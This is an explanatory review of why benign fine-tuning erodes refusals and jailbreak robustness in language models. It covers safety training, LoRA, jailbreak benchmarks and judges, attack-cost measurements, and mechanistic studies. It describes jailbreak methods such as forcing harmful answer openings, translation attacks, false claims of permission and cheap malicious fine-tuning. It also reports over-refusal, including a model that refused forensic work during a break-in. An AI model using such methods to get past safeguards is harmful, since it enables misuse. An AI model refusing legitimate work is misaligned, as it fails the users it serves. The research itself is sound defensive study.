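# Fine-Tuning Cost and Adversarial Robustness in Safety-Tuned Language Models

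## Safety tuning, fine-tuning and deliberate manipulation

Before releasing a large language model, developers train it to refuse some requests, such as those for malware or bomb instructions. Many companies then fine-tune the released model, training it further on their own documents so that it does one job well. Fine-tuning costs little, but it often makes the model easier to manipulate, even when the data contain nothing harmful. A team from Stanford, Princeton, Virginia Tech and IBM first demonstrated this effect and summarised it for policymakers in Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024). It remains unclear whether a company can fine-tune a model cheaply and keep it resistant to manipulation, and what it must pay for beyond the training run.

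For example, a lender might want a model to review loan files. Each file contains an application, payslips and a credit history, and the model must recommend approval or rejection and give reasons that would satisfy an auditor. This is compliance work, meaning tasks that apply laws, regulations or company policy. The developer supplies the starting model, which is the model as released, with its refusals in place. The lender then trains it on a few thousand past decisions. This is benign fine-tuning because the lender doesn't intend to weaken the model's safeguards. The ordinary user is a loan officer who asks the finished assistant routine questions. Eventually a manipulator will also use it, perhaps a broker with a commission at stake or an outsider who has found the chat window.

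The lender can fine-tune a model in two ways. It can send its data to the developer's fine-tuning service, without handling the model itself. Stanford HAI listed OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon as offering or planning such services by January 2024. Or it can download an open-weight model, whose internal numbers anyone may copy, and train it on rented machines. Either way, the developer's published safety tests do not cover the lender's model, because the developer ran them on the model before this fine-tuning.

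### How developers train refusals

In safety tuning, the developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests and answer legitimate ones. This usually begins with supervised examples. The developer collects requests, pairs each with a desired answer, and adjusts the model to make those answers more probable. The dataset can be small. The supervised set in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) had 4,000 prompts from a safety collection and 16,000 ordinary instructions, included to keep the model useful.

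Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. *QA-LIGN* (2025) describes a simple way to make such pairs without human labellers. A safety-tuned Llama model and a version of the same model without safety tuning each answer a harmful prompt, and the safety-tuned model's answer is marked as preferred. For that experiment, 1,600 harmful prompts were enough.

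Large developers combine these steps with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and a scoring system rewards the good ones. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the version that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Each answer gets a helpfulness score and a safety score, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product. A fully helpful answer that seriously breaks the policy scores 1 × 0 = 0, while a polite refusal that points to a safe alternative might score 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The model therefore learns to give whatever part of an answer is safe, whereas older training taught it either to answer in full or to refuse.

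Partial answers make refusals harder to define. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) classifies responses by their content. A response counts as a harmful answer if it gives substantial material that directly helps with the harmful request, even if it opens with an apology or an ethical warning. Everything else counts as a refusal, including a response that begins with "Sure" but contains nothing useful.

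### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers arranged in large tables called matrices. Full fine-tuning updates all of them. The main difficulty is memory, because the training program has to hold every weight along with extra data used to work out how to change it. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) report in *LoRA* that fully fine-tuning GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, requires 1.2 terabytes of graphics memory. Full fine-tuning also requires a separate full copy of the model for each task.

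Their alternative, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition. Where the starting model multiplies its input by a matrix W, the adapted model multiplies it by

W + BA

in which W stays fixed and only B and A change. If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, and the company chooses it, usually small.

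A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a common size in models of seven or eight billion weights, contains 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 8, B and A each contain 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 numbers, so LoRA trains 65,536 numbers, or about 0.4% as many. B starts as all zeros, which makes the product BA zero, so training begins from exactly the starting model. After training, the company can permanently add BA into W, and the adapted model runs as fast as the original. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes and the file for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

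Although B and A together contain only 0.4% as many numbers as W, their product is also a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so adding it can change every number in W. The rank limits these changes to combinations of at most eight independent patterns. Whether eight patterns are enough to disturb a model's refusals has to be tested experimentally.

### Plain requests, jailbreaks and the rules of the task

Papers on this subject often use "safety" for different abilities, and a model can have one without another. One is the ability to refuse an undisguised harmful request. For example, the lender's assistant should decline if somebody openly asks it for malware.

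A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Jailbreaks are harder to resist than direct requests. A universal jailbreak can be reused and works on most requests of a given kind. Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps refusing despite such deliberate attempts to manipulate it.

An assistant used for a regulated task also has to follow the rules that govern it. Suppose a manager asks the assistant to justify rejecting a loan applicant and hints that her religion is the reason. An assistant that complies has helped break fair-lending rules, but the request isn't overtly dangerous like one for a bomb recipe, and a general safety test would probably contain nothing like it.

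Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, show how far these abilities can diverge in one model. They trained a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate for generally harmful requests fell from 91.5% to 87.5%, a drop that a compliance team might accept. On adversarial prompts about fair lending, its refusal rate fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of responses that relied on protected attributes such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%.

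All of the fair-lending percentages are multiples of 1/24, so the test probably had only about 24 prompts, and 8.3% would be two of them. The prompts were also adversarial, so the result reflects both knowledge of the rules and resistance to manipulation. The result from before the lender's training may be more informative. The starting model refused more than nine in ten harmful requests but already failed nearly every fair-lending prompt. The developer's safety tuning had done little to prevent these failures, so fine-tuning could not make them much worse.

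### Refusal rate, attack success rate and over-refusal

The refusal rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. The attack success rate is the share of harmful or manipulative test prompts that get a harmful answer. Over-refusal is declining legitimate requests that only look harmful, such as a fraud investigator at the lender asking how people forge payslips. Safety drift is the change in any of these behaviours between the starting model and the fine-tuned one.

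Invented figures for the loan assistant show why one number will not do:

| Test | Starting model | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 200 plain harmful requests | 190 refused: refusal rate 95% | 180 refused: refusal rate 90% |
| The same 200 requests, rewritten as jailbreaks | 30 harmful answers: attack success rate 15% | 90 harmful answers: attack success rate 45% |
| 100 legitimate requests that look harmful | 12 refused: over-refusal 12% | 5 refused: over-refusal 5% |

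A team that looked only at the top row would see a small loss and miss that manipulation now works three times as often, as the middle row shows. The bottom row shows an improvement that the loan officers will notice and like. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake, since a model that refuses everything scores perfectly on the first two rows but is useless.

Ordinary questions will not expose over-refusal either. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) compares several jailbreak defences on diffusion language models, which refine a whole stretch of text at once instead of writing word by word. Two of the defences kept refusals of ordinary science, mathematics and coding questions below 1%, but on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, they raised refusals by 8 and 16 percentage points over the undefended model's 12%. Over-refusal also causes problems in practice. According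 to Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence*, the main cloud model at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, refused to analyse forensic data while the company was dealing with a break-in in July 2026.

### Test sets and judges

A handful of public test sets supply most of the harmful prompts in this literature:

- HarmBench, from Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, has 510 harmful behaviours, 110 of them involving images, and a trained classifier that judges most of the answers.
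- AdvBench has 520 prompts written by a language model, many of them near-duplicates; 24 ask for bomb-making instructions, by the count of Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*.
- StrongREJECT, which Souly and colleagues built in response, has 313 forbidden prompts and scores each answer by how specific and convincing it is, with zero for a refusal.
- SORRY-Bench has 440 unsafe instructions, ten for each of 44 topics, plus 8,800 rewordings in other styles, languages and encodings.

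XSTest and the much larger *OR-Bench* (2024) test for over-refusal. *OR-Bench* has 80,000 prompts, a hard subset of 1,000, and 600 toxic prompts that a model should refuse.

The choice of test set can reverse a conclusion about a model's safety. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on medical data and found that it refused 79.5% of HarmBench requests but 22.1% of AdvBench requests.

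The method of judging success matters even more. Many early papers counted an attack as successful if the response lacked stock refusal phrases. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, applied that method to a translation-based attack on three models and counted 144 successes in 150 cases, or 96.0%. Four cases, or 2.7%, counted as successes when a language model scored the answers for specific, convincing content. On one of the three models, most of the final responses only translated the request back into English. Souly and colleagues had measured the same bias against human raters two years earlier. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase-matching overstated the harm in responses by 0.48 on average, while the HarmBench classifier and their own scorer were each off by about 0.01.

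The attack success rate also depends on the number of tries, since many studies count a request as broken if any attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of p = 1%, where the chance is about 60% after 90 tries, though the model is no weaker on any single try. Attack success rates from different papers are therefore seldom comparable. A before-and-after comparison within one study, with the same prompts, judge and number of tries, is much more reliable.

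### What manipulation looks like in 2026

Academic attacks can be elaborate, using computer searches to find strings of text that bypass a model's safeguards, but the attackers whom security firms catch mostly use simpler methods. In August 2026 Cisco Talos, the threat-intelligence group of the network company Cisco, published *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study of prompt histories and working files that hackers had left exposed. The logs came from machines running coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). The analysts found no sophisticated encoding. Most of the time the attacker simply claimed to have permission, and the model complied. Models objected in some cases, at times only after they had supplied the working tool.

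This evidence comes from people who carelessly left their logs where others could find them, and skilled attackers may well work differently. Cisco Talos also gives no overall success rate. The finding is still relevant to the lender because compliance work involves many legitimate claims of authority, such as managers approving exceptions and auditors requesting restricted files. A model trained to act on such claims has to identify the false ones from little more than the text.

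Robustness can also be measured by how much an attack costs the attacker. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, ran attacks assembled automatically from known building blocks against four leading models and estimated the cost of finding one universal jailbreak. It defined a universal jailbreak as an attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons or hacking (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) put the cost at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one by the same method would cost more than $14,000.

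A price is easier to reason about than a percentage because a lender can compare it with what a manipulator stands to gain. But these prices assume a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's own toolkit. When experts chose the combinations, the number of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 rose from 63 to 385, although the experts tried half as many combinations. Robustness can also be measured in time. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the UK AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) reported that the time needed to break some models had grown from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, though testers eventually broke every system.

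Both sets of figures describe whole products. A developer may supplement the model's own refusals with filters on inputs and outputs, and with monitors that check the model's reasoning. A lender that downloads an open-weight model gets the refusals but has to build the filters and monitors itself. Davies found open-weight models about fifteen times easier to compromise than closed systems.

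## Why training on harmless data weakens refusals

Training a model on harmless data, such as a lender's past loan decisions, often weakens its refusals, even though the data contain no bomb recipes and nothing to suggest that the model may help with one. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and each implies a different remedy. If refusals depend on the opening words of an answer, a company could limit how much training changes those words. If training erases the model's ability to recognise harmful requests, the model has to relearn it.

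### The first words of an answer

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on the text so far. Safety-tuned models begin their refusals with the same few phrases. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B-Chat the 330 harmful instructions in the HEx-PHI test set, and 96.1% of the answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They argue that safety tuning mostly changes the probabilities of these opening tokens. Once a harmful answer has begun, the model is about as likely to continue it as it was before safety tuning.

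Two of their experiments support this. In one, they used the Llama-2 model from before safety tuning, which gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. Forcing each answer to begin "I apologize, but I cannot" lowered that rate to 2.1% without further training. In the other, they forced the safety-tuned model to begin with the opening tokens of a harmful answer. Five tokens raised the attack success rate from near zero to 42.1%, and forty raised it to 57.0%.

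The usual training methods make this shortcut likely. People who write example refusals refuse from the first sentence, so the examples never show a model how to stop partway through a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens its answers to harmful requests with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalised for continuing one.

Some invented figures show why the opening matters so much. Suppose that a model opens its answer to a harmful request with a refusal 98% of the time. After a refusing opening the rest of the answer is harmful in 1% of cases, and after any other opening in 90%. The chance of a harmful answer is

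0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 2.8%

Now suppose that fine-tuning lowers the probability of a refusing opening to 80% and changes nothing else:

0.80 × 0.01 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 18.8%

The shift makes harmful answers almost seven times as likely, though it changes only how the model starts its responses. If the model gave a harmful answer after only 10% of the other openings, the rate after the shift would be just 2.8%.

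Harmless data can cause such a shift when its style differs from the model's own. Chat models tend to begin ordinary answers with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the examples in a task dataset start directly with the summary or the database query. The model gives those direct openings a low probability, so the first tokens produce by far the largest changes to the weights. Qi and colleagues suggest that these changes also affect the openings of refusals. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on dialogue summaries, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.1% within ten training steps, but only to 25.5% after more than 600.

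To test the idea, the researchers penalised changes in token probabilities during training, heavily for the first five tokens and lightly for the rest. After training on summaries, the attack success rate was 3.2%, compared with 23.4% without the penalties, and the quality of the summaries barely fell. However, a light penalty on every token did nearly as well, at 3.9%. Protecting the first five tokens mattered far more when the researchers trained on 100 openly harmful examples. The light penalty alone left the attack success rate at 86.2%, and adding the heavy penalty on the first five tokens cut it to 4.6%. The experiment therefore supports the explanation better for malicious fine-tuning than for benign fine-tuning.

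Different training can make refusals less shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that, on three models, a staged version of preference training suppressed the text between the 20th and the 100th token of an unsafe answer 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training did. Qi and colleagues studied Llama-2 and the first Gemma models, but a developer who trains differently may release a starting model whose refusals depend less on the opening of the answer.

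### A small safety region in the weights

A model with eight billion weights corresponds to a point in a space with eight billion dimensions, and training moves that point. A direction in this space is a fixed pattern of weight changes, and a subspace consists of all the combinations of some set of directions. A popular explanation is that safety occupies a subspace of very few dimensions, and that training on a new task overwrites it.

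Some measurements do show safety concentrated in a small part of a model. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which altering a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its refusals, while altering a random 3% had a negligible effect. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much small weight changes in different directions affect the probability of a correct response. The most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the sensitivity in the top 64 directions when the correct response was a refusal, and 27% when it was the answer to a science question.

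Even if safety depends on a small region of weight space, ordinary learning might use the same directions. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether safety has its own directions in five Llama and Qwen models. They subtracted each model's weights before safety tuning from its weights afterwards, and took the directions with the largest changes as the candidate safety subspace. They then fine-tuned the safety-tuned models on a mixture of 80% maths problems and 20% harmful answers, and deleted the part of the resulting update that lay in that subspace. This reduced both harmful answers and maths accuracy, and maths accuracy fell faster than when they deleted random directions. If the candidate directions had held only safety, the deletion should have reduced harmful answers without affecting maths accuracy.

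Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the directions that different kinds of training use, with a score that is 0 when two sets of directions are at right angles and 1 when they coincide. The strongest overlap was between harmful training and maths training, although one would expect harmful training to overlap most with the safety tuning it undoes. They conclude that these directions serve learning in general, and that no method can filter the harm out of an update without losing some of the useful learning.

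Their result has limits. In the three-billion-parameter Qwen model, the mixed training raised the harmfulness score only from 1.47 to 1.99 on a five-point scale, which leaves little room to detect a selective effect. They also examined the directions that changed most, and safety might depend on directions that changed less. They concede that there may be safety directions that simple weight subtraction cannot recover. Seth and colleagues' software includes repair methods that assume a safety subspace exists, but they leave users to test that assumption on their own models.

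### Drift and the risk of individual examples

In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked a model's weights throughout benign fine-tuning. The overlap between useful and harmful learning may explain what they observed. They first trained a model on 3,000 unsafe examples and used the change in its weights to define a danger direction. Preference training on 10,000 safety examples gave them a safety direction. They then fine-tuned three models on Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of everyday instructions with answers.

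In all six combinations, the weights moved steadily in the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction. If benign training simply reversed safety tuning, the weights should have moved clearly backwards along the safety direction, but they moved backwards only slightly at most. One possible reason is that unsafe examples teach a model both harmful content and the habit of answering whatever someone asks. Alpaca and Dolly also teach that habit, so part of the "danger" direction may just be direct answering.

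Wang and colleagues used these directions to score the risk of each training example. They calculate the weight update that the example would cause on its own, scale it to length one in each weight matrix, and compare it with both directions:

risk = sum over all matrices of (update · danger direction − update · safety direction)

The dot product measures how far the update points along a direction. If an example's update has a component of 0.05 along the danger direction and 0.01 along the safety direction in some matrix, that matrix adds 0.04 to the score. Without the scaling, short answers get high scores whether or not they do much damage.

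To check the scores, the team ranked the examples in Dolly by risk, took five groups of 1,000 from across the ranking, and trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each. From the riskiest group to the safest, the attack success rates were 71.3%, 29.5%, 10.2%, 7.3% and 2.6%. Across models, datasets and two versions of the danger direction, the scores ranked the groups correctly in 10 of 12 cases. A model that judged how safe each example looked ranked them correctly in only one of six, so reading the text is a poor way to find the risky examples. Scores from Qwen3-8B also ranked the groups correctly for the 32-billion-parameter version, where the attack success rate fell from 28.9% in the riskiest group to 2.0% in the safest.

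A lender could in principle use such scores to drop the riskiest loan files before training, but it would first have to train the reference models and calculate an update for every example. The scores also depend on the model weights from which the calculation starts. When Wang and colleagues started from weights where small changes had little effect on safety, the top group's attack success rate fell from 71.3% to 38.4%, which means the scores had missed many of the worst examples. Loan files also resemble one another far more than everyday instructions do, so the scores may separate them less well.

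### Updates that curve towards the safety region

If safety occupies a small subspace of the weights, a random update would fall almost entirely outside it. With eight safety directions among eight billion, only about a billionth of the update's squared length would fall inside. Real updates are not random, but an engineer could check that the first one is at right angles to the safety directions, or force it to be. Springer and colleagues argue that this check gives false reassurance, because later updates can still turn towards the subspace.

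Their argument follows the path of the weights during training. Write g for the gradient of the task loss at the start, meaning the direction in which the model's error on the new task rises fastest. Training moves the weights the opposite way. Write H for the curvature of the loss, which determines how the gradient changes as the weights move. After a short training time t, the weights have moved by approximately

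−t g + (t²/2) H g

The first term gives the initial direction of the path. Even if that direction avoids the safety directions completely, the second term can curve the path into them.

A model with just two weights, x and y, shows how this happens. Let refusals depend only on y, so that moving y away from zero costs ½λy² in safety, where λ is how sharply safety reacts. Let the task loss be −x + cxy, and start with both weights at zero. At that point the task pushes only on x, and the update is exactly at right angles to the safety direction. As soon as x has grown, however, the term cxy starts to push on y as well. After time t, x is about t and y is about −ct²/2. The safety loss is therefore

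½ λ (ct²/2)² = λc²t⁴/8

Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. If c is zero, the task never pushes on y and refusals stay intact.

The paper proves a general version under three conditions. Safety must be concentrated in a few sharply curved directions, the first update must nearly avoid them, and the bend must point into them with at least some strength γ, which plays the part of c. If ε is the small overlap at the start, the movement into the safety directions, weighted by how sensitive they are, is at least

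(γ/2) t² − εt

apart from terms of order t³. The safety loss then grows at least in proportion to λγ²t⁴. Springer and colleagues conclude that a method which removes the safety directions from the updates once, at the outset, protects the model only for a while. It would have to recalculate them as training proceeds.

The theorem correctly describes what can happen, but it holds only for some short period after fine-tuning starts, and it doesn't specify how long. Its lower bound is also negative, and so uninformative, until t exceeds 2ε/γ. Most importantly, the team did not measure γ in any real model, because calculating the curvature required too much computation. They confirmed that safety is concentrated in a few directions and found that, in full fine-tuning, finished updates that overlapped more with those directions generally went with more harmful answers. Because this comparison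 used only finished updates, it doesn't show that the weights first moved clear of the safety directions and turned toward them later.

With LoRA, the overlap did not track the harm clearly. One LoRA result also shows that the damage does not always occur. Springer and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on 100 maths problems, and its harmfulness score, on a scale from 1 to 5, went from 1.11 to 1.10. The same problems raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 1.24 to 3.63. Either the three conditions don't hold for every model and task, or the damage is sometimes too small to matter.

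Researchers also disagree about how sharp the safety directions are. Guo and colleagues found that safety tuning makes refusals roughly 100 times less sensitive to weight changes in most layers. Sensitivity increased again only after benign fine-tuning, and only in the last layers. The theorem requires sensitivity to be concentrated, not necessarily high, so these results don't refute it. But they fit poorly with the idea that small weight changes easily break the starting model's refusals.

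### Recognising harm without refusing

When fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals, the model may no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them and answer anyway. Refusal rates look the same in both cases, so researchers have to examine the model's internal states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next.

Guo and colleagues argued for the second possibility in September 2026. They ran five passes of full fine-tuning over 100 Alpaca examples, and the attack success rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HEx-PHI rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. For a version with additional training on about 10,000 safety examples, the rate rose from zero to 59.6%. When they translated this second model's internal states into words, layer by layer, they found that the signal for refusing still grew towards the end, but the signal for answering now grew earlier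 and ended up stronger. They describe safety tuning as a routing problem in which the model has learned to send harmful requests to a refusal, and benign training disturbs the last part of the route.

Part of the evidence for that location is weaker than it looks. Copying the final layer's state from the safety-tuned model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. But that state determines the next token almost by itself, so copying it would restore the refusal wherever the damage had occurred. The sensitivity measurements are better evidence. In one component of the last layer, sensitivity rose 11.2-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for science questions.

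The training also lowered the original Llama model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%. Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as mild, but few companies would deploy a model that had lost so much.

In November 2026, a much larger study confirmed that the distinction survives under gentler training. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used probes, simple formulas that score how harmful a request is from the model's internal state. They fitted the probes on eight starting models and applied them unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. An unchanged probe works only if the information is still where it was, whereas a newly fitted one could find it even if it had moved.

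The probes read the model's internal state at the last token of the request and at the last formatting token before the answer. At the end of the request, they separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 models, including one that gave harmful answers to 91.7% of the harmful requests. Just before the answer, the gap between harmful and harmless requests had typically shrunk to 38% of its original size in the 84 models whose rate of harmful answers had risen by at least ten percentage points, compared with 87% in the others. The harmful requests that a model went on to answer had moved furthest towards the harmless side.

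One of their examples is a request for instructions on robbing a bank. On a scale where the average harmless request scores 0 and the average harmful one scores 1, this request scored 1.02 in the starting Llama model, measured just before the answer. After training on Alpaca, it scored 0.52, and the model began to plan the robbery. After training on maths problems, it scored 1.01, and the model still refused.

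Cao and colleagues found that the probes had partly learned the style of their test sets. On requests from other sources, the probes were less accurate even in the starting models, and the models with weakened refusals kept 84% of the separation at the end of the request, compared with 46% just before the answer. The results also conflict with Guo and colleagues' account of where the change begins. In five of the eight models it was visible by the middle layers, so it can't be only a disturbance of the last layer.

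Harmfulness also remains detectable in the model's internal state further into the answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that if one inserts the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful answer, the model's state at those tokens clearly indicates that the content is harmful. This signal gets clearer as the answer gets longer, and it is much weaker at the answer's ordinary words.

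If a model still recognises harmful requests after fine-tuning, a few safety examples should be enough to restore its refusals, because they only have to link that recognition to refusal again. Guo and colleagues found that ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to zero after training on 100 benign examples, and that 50 were enough after training on 5,000. For some models, starting each answer with "I'm sorry" removed most of the harmful answers without any further training.

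The success of that fixed opening doesn't show that the safety tuning has survived, because Qi and colleagues had obtained the same effect in a model with no safety tuning. Ten examples of refusals might also teach a model to refuse too much, and the knowledge and reading tests that Guo and colleagues ran after the repair would not detect this. The results may also not apply to the lender, because these studies used openly harmful requests, which starting models recognise easily. The credit-risk assistant that Seth and colleagues studied had failed nearly all of the fair-lending prompts before its fine-tuning, so it may never have had the recognition of harm that the repair reconnects to refusal.

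### What the explanations predict

The explanations could all be true at once. A model could detect a harmful request but lose the link to a refusal because a few shared directions in its weights have moved, and the effect could appear in the first word of its answer. But the explanations make different predictions, and researchers have directly tested only some of them.

| Explanation | Prediction | Result so far |
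|---|---|---|
| Refusals depend on the opening | Protecting the first tokens preserves refusals | Holds for harmful training data; for benign data, light protection of every token did nearly as well |
| Safety has its own small subspace | Deleting those directions from an update reduces harm and spares useful learning | Failed in the tests by Ponkshe and colleagues, which covered only the largest directions |
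| Updates curve into the safety subspace | Updates that begin outside it turn inwards, and damage grows with the fourth power of time | Untested in a real model |
| Recognition survives and the link to refusal fails | Internal signs of harm persist while refusals fall, and a few examples restore refusals | Both confirmed, in models of up to 32 billion parameters for the first and eight billion for the second |

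Growth with the fourth power of time would start slowly and then accelerate rapidly. The summary training by Qi and colleagues did most of its damage in the first ten steps, which fits an early shock to the opening tokens better. Wang and colleagues trained much more gently, and the damage came late. The safety score of Qwen3-8B fell only from about 5 to 4 while the weights covered most of their distance in the danger direction, then dropped below 1 as the movement slowed. A curved path isn't needed to explain this late collapse, since a model may stay safe through a certain amount of drift and then fail.

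The checkpoints that Cao and colleagues saved during training support the same conclusion. After 25 of 200 steps, the gap just before the answer had nearly finished shrinking, while the rate of harmful answers had risen by only 9 of an eventual 22 percentage points. A company that tracks only the refusal rate during training would therefore notice the problem late.

Studies differ on how well careful data selection protects refusals. Wang and colleagues reduced the attack success rate to a few per cent by leaving out examples that push the weights in a harmful direction. Guo and colleagues trained on the 100 Alpaca examples whose updates least resembled those of harmful training, and the attack success rate still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for a random selection. The two teams scored examples differently, but the intensity of training probably matters more. Guo and colleagues updated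 all the weights at ten times the learning rate that Wang and colleagues used for full fine-tuning. Careful selection may work only when training is gentle, because harsh enough training can do damage with almost any data.

No study has shown that the change in the model's internal state just before it answers causes the loss of refusals. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim, and the change might only accompany some other cause. A direct test would hold that state steady during fine-tuning and check whether the model still refuses harmful requests. It would also have to include jailbreaks, because most of the experiments behind these explanations measured responses to plain harmful requests.

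## Measured robustness before and after fine-tuning

Most studies of fine-tuning have tested models with plain harmful requests, not jailbreaks. A model that starts to answer plain harmful requests has almost certainly become easier to manipulate too, but it may have lost robustness even if it still refuses them.

### The first demonstrations

Qi, Zeng and colleagues first showed this loss of robustness in October 2023, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's service, and the open-weight Llama 2, using some training data designed to do damage. According to Stanford HAI's policy brief, one run on OpenAI's service cost $0.20, and afterwards the model answered requests for bomb-making instructions and malware, though the team had trained it on neither. Another run used 10 to 100 examples that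 contained nothing explicitly harmful and only taught the model to be more responsive to users. Content filters did not flag these examples, but the model again began to answer many kinds of harmful request.

The team also trained both models on standard instruction datasets, as a well-meaning company might. Harmful answers to plain requests became more common, though less so than after the training designed to do damage. Other teams have since found the same effect in many open-weight models.

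Researchers at Cisco, which sells security tests for AI models, compared Llama-2-7B with three versions that Microsoft researchers had trained further for biomedicine, finance and law. They sent each model the same 250 jailbreak prompts and gave every response two scores from 0 to 4, one for how far it followed the prompt's instructions and one for how harmful it was.

| Measure | Llama-2-7B | The three domain models |
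|---|---|---|
| Average score for following the jailbreak's instructions | 0.54 | 1.66 to 1.73 |
| Average score for harmfulness | 0.10 | 1.05 to 1.10 |
| Share of responses with a harmfulness score above 1 | 1.6% | 26.4% to 27.6% |

Cisco's headline is that the fine-tuned models were over 3 times as susceptible to jailbreaks and over 22 times as likely to answer harmfully. The factor of 3 is the ratio of the scores for following instructions. The factor of 22 compares odds, meaning the number of harmful responses divided by the number of harmless ones:

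(26.4 / 73.6) ÷ (1.6 / 98.4) ≈ 22

The share of harmful responses rose about 17-fold, but this ratio is unstable because the starting share, 1.6% of 250 prompts, is only four responses. If Llama-2-7B had given six harmful responses before fine-tuning, the ratio would have been about 11. The increase of roughly 25 percentage points is a more stable measure.

The medical, financial and legal models got almost identical scores, which suggests that their shared training method, rather than the content of the texts, made them easier to jailbreak. Microsoft's researchers had trained them on large collections of domain text mixed with general instructions, which is much more training than a few thousand loan files would provide. Cisco's study therefore shows that specialised models can be far easier to jailbreak than their starting model, but it gives a poor estimate of the effect of a short, cheap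 training run.

### The same training on different models and data

The most systematic figures for a short fine-tuning run come from Seth and colleagues (September 2026). They trained four models with LoRA at rank 16 for one pass over the data, varying only the model and the kind of data. They then averaged each model's refusal rate over seven test sets. The table shows the change in that average in percentage points, with a dash for each combination they did not test.

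| Starting model | Refusal rate before | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

Fifteen of the 16 fine-tuned models refused less than their starting model, and the other's refusal rate didn't change. Fine-tuning on maths data lowered the refusal rate by at most 5.6 points, while general instruction data lowered it by 26 to 44. Code data left Qwen3-4B almost unchanged but cut the refusal rate of Llama-3.2-3B from 78.1% to 13.6%. A company therefore can't predict the drop from the type of data alone, or from another company's experience with a different model. Legal data, the closest to compliance work, lowered the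 refusal rates of the two Llama models by 28 and 36 points.

These averages are weak evidence of how well the models resist manipulation, because only one of the seven test sets, with 500 prompts from WildJailbreak, consists of jailbreaks. The rest are plain requests. Averaging can hide a large loss on one test. If the 5.6 points that Llama-3.2-3B lost after maths training had all come from WildJailbreak, its refusal rate on jailbreaks would have fallen by 7 × 5.6 ≈ 39 points. The small losses in the maths column are therefore reassuring only about plain requests.

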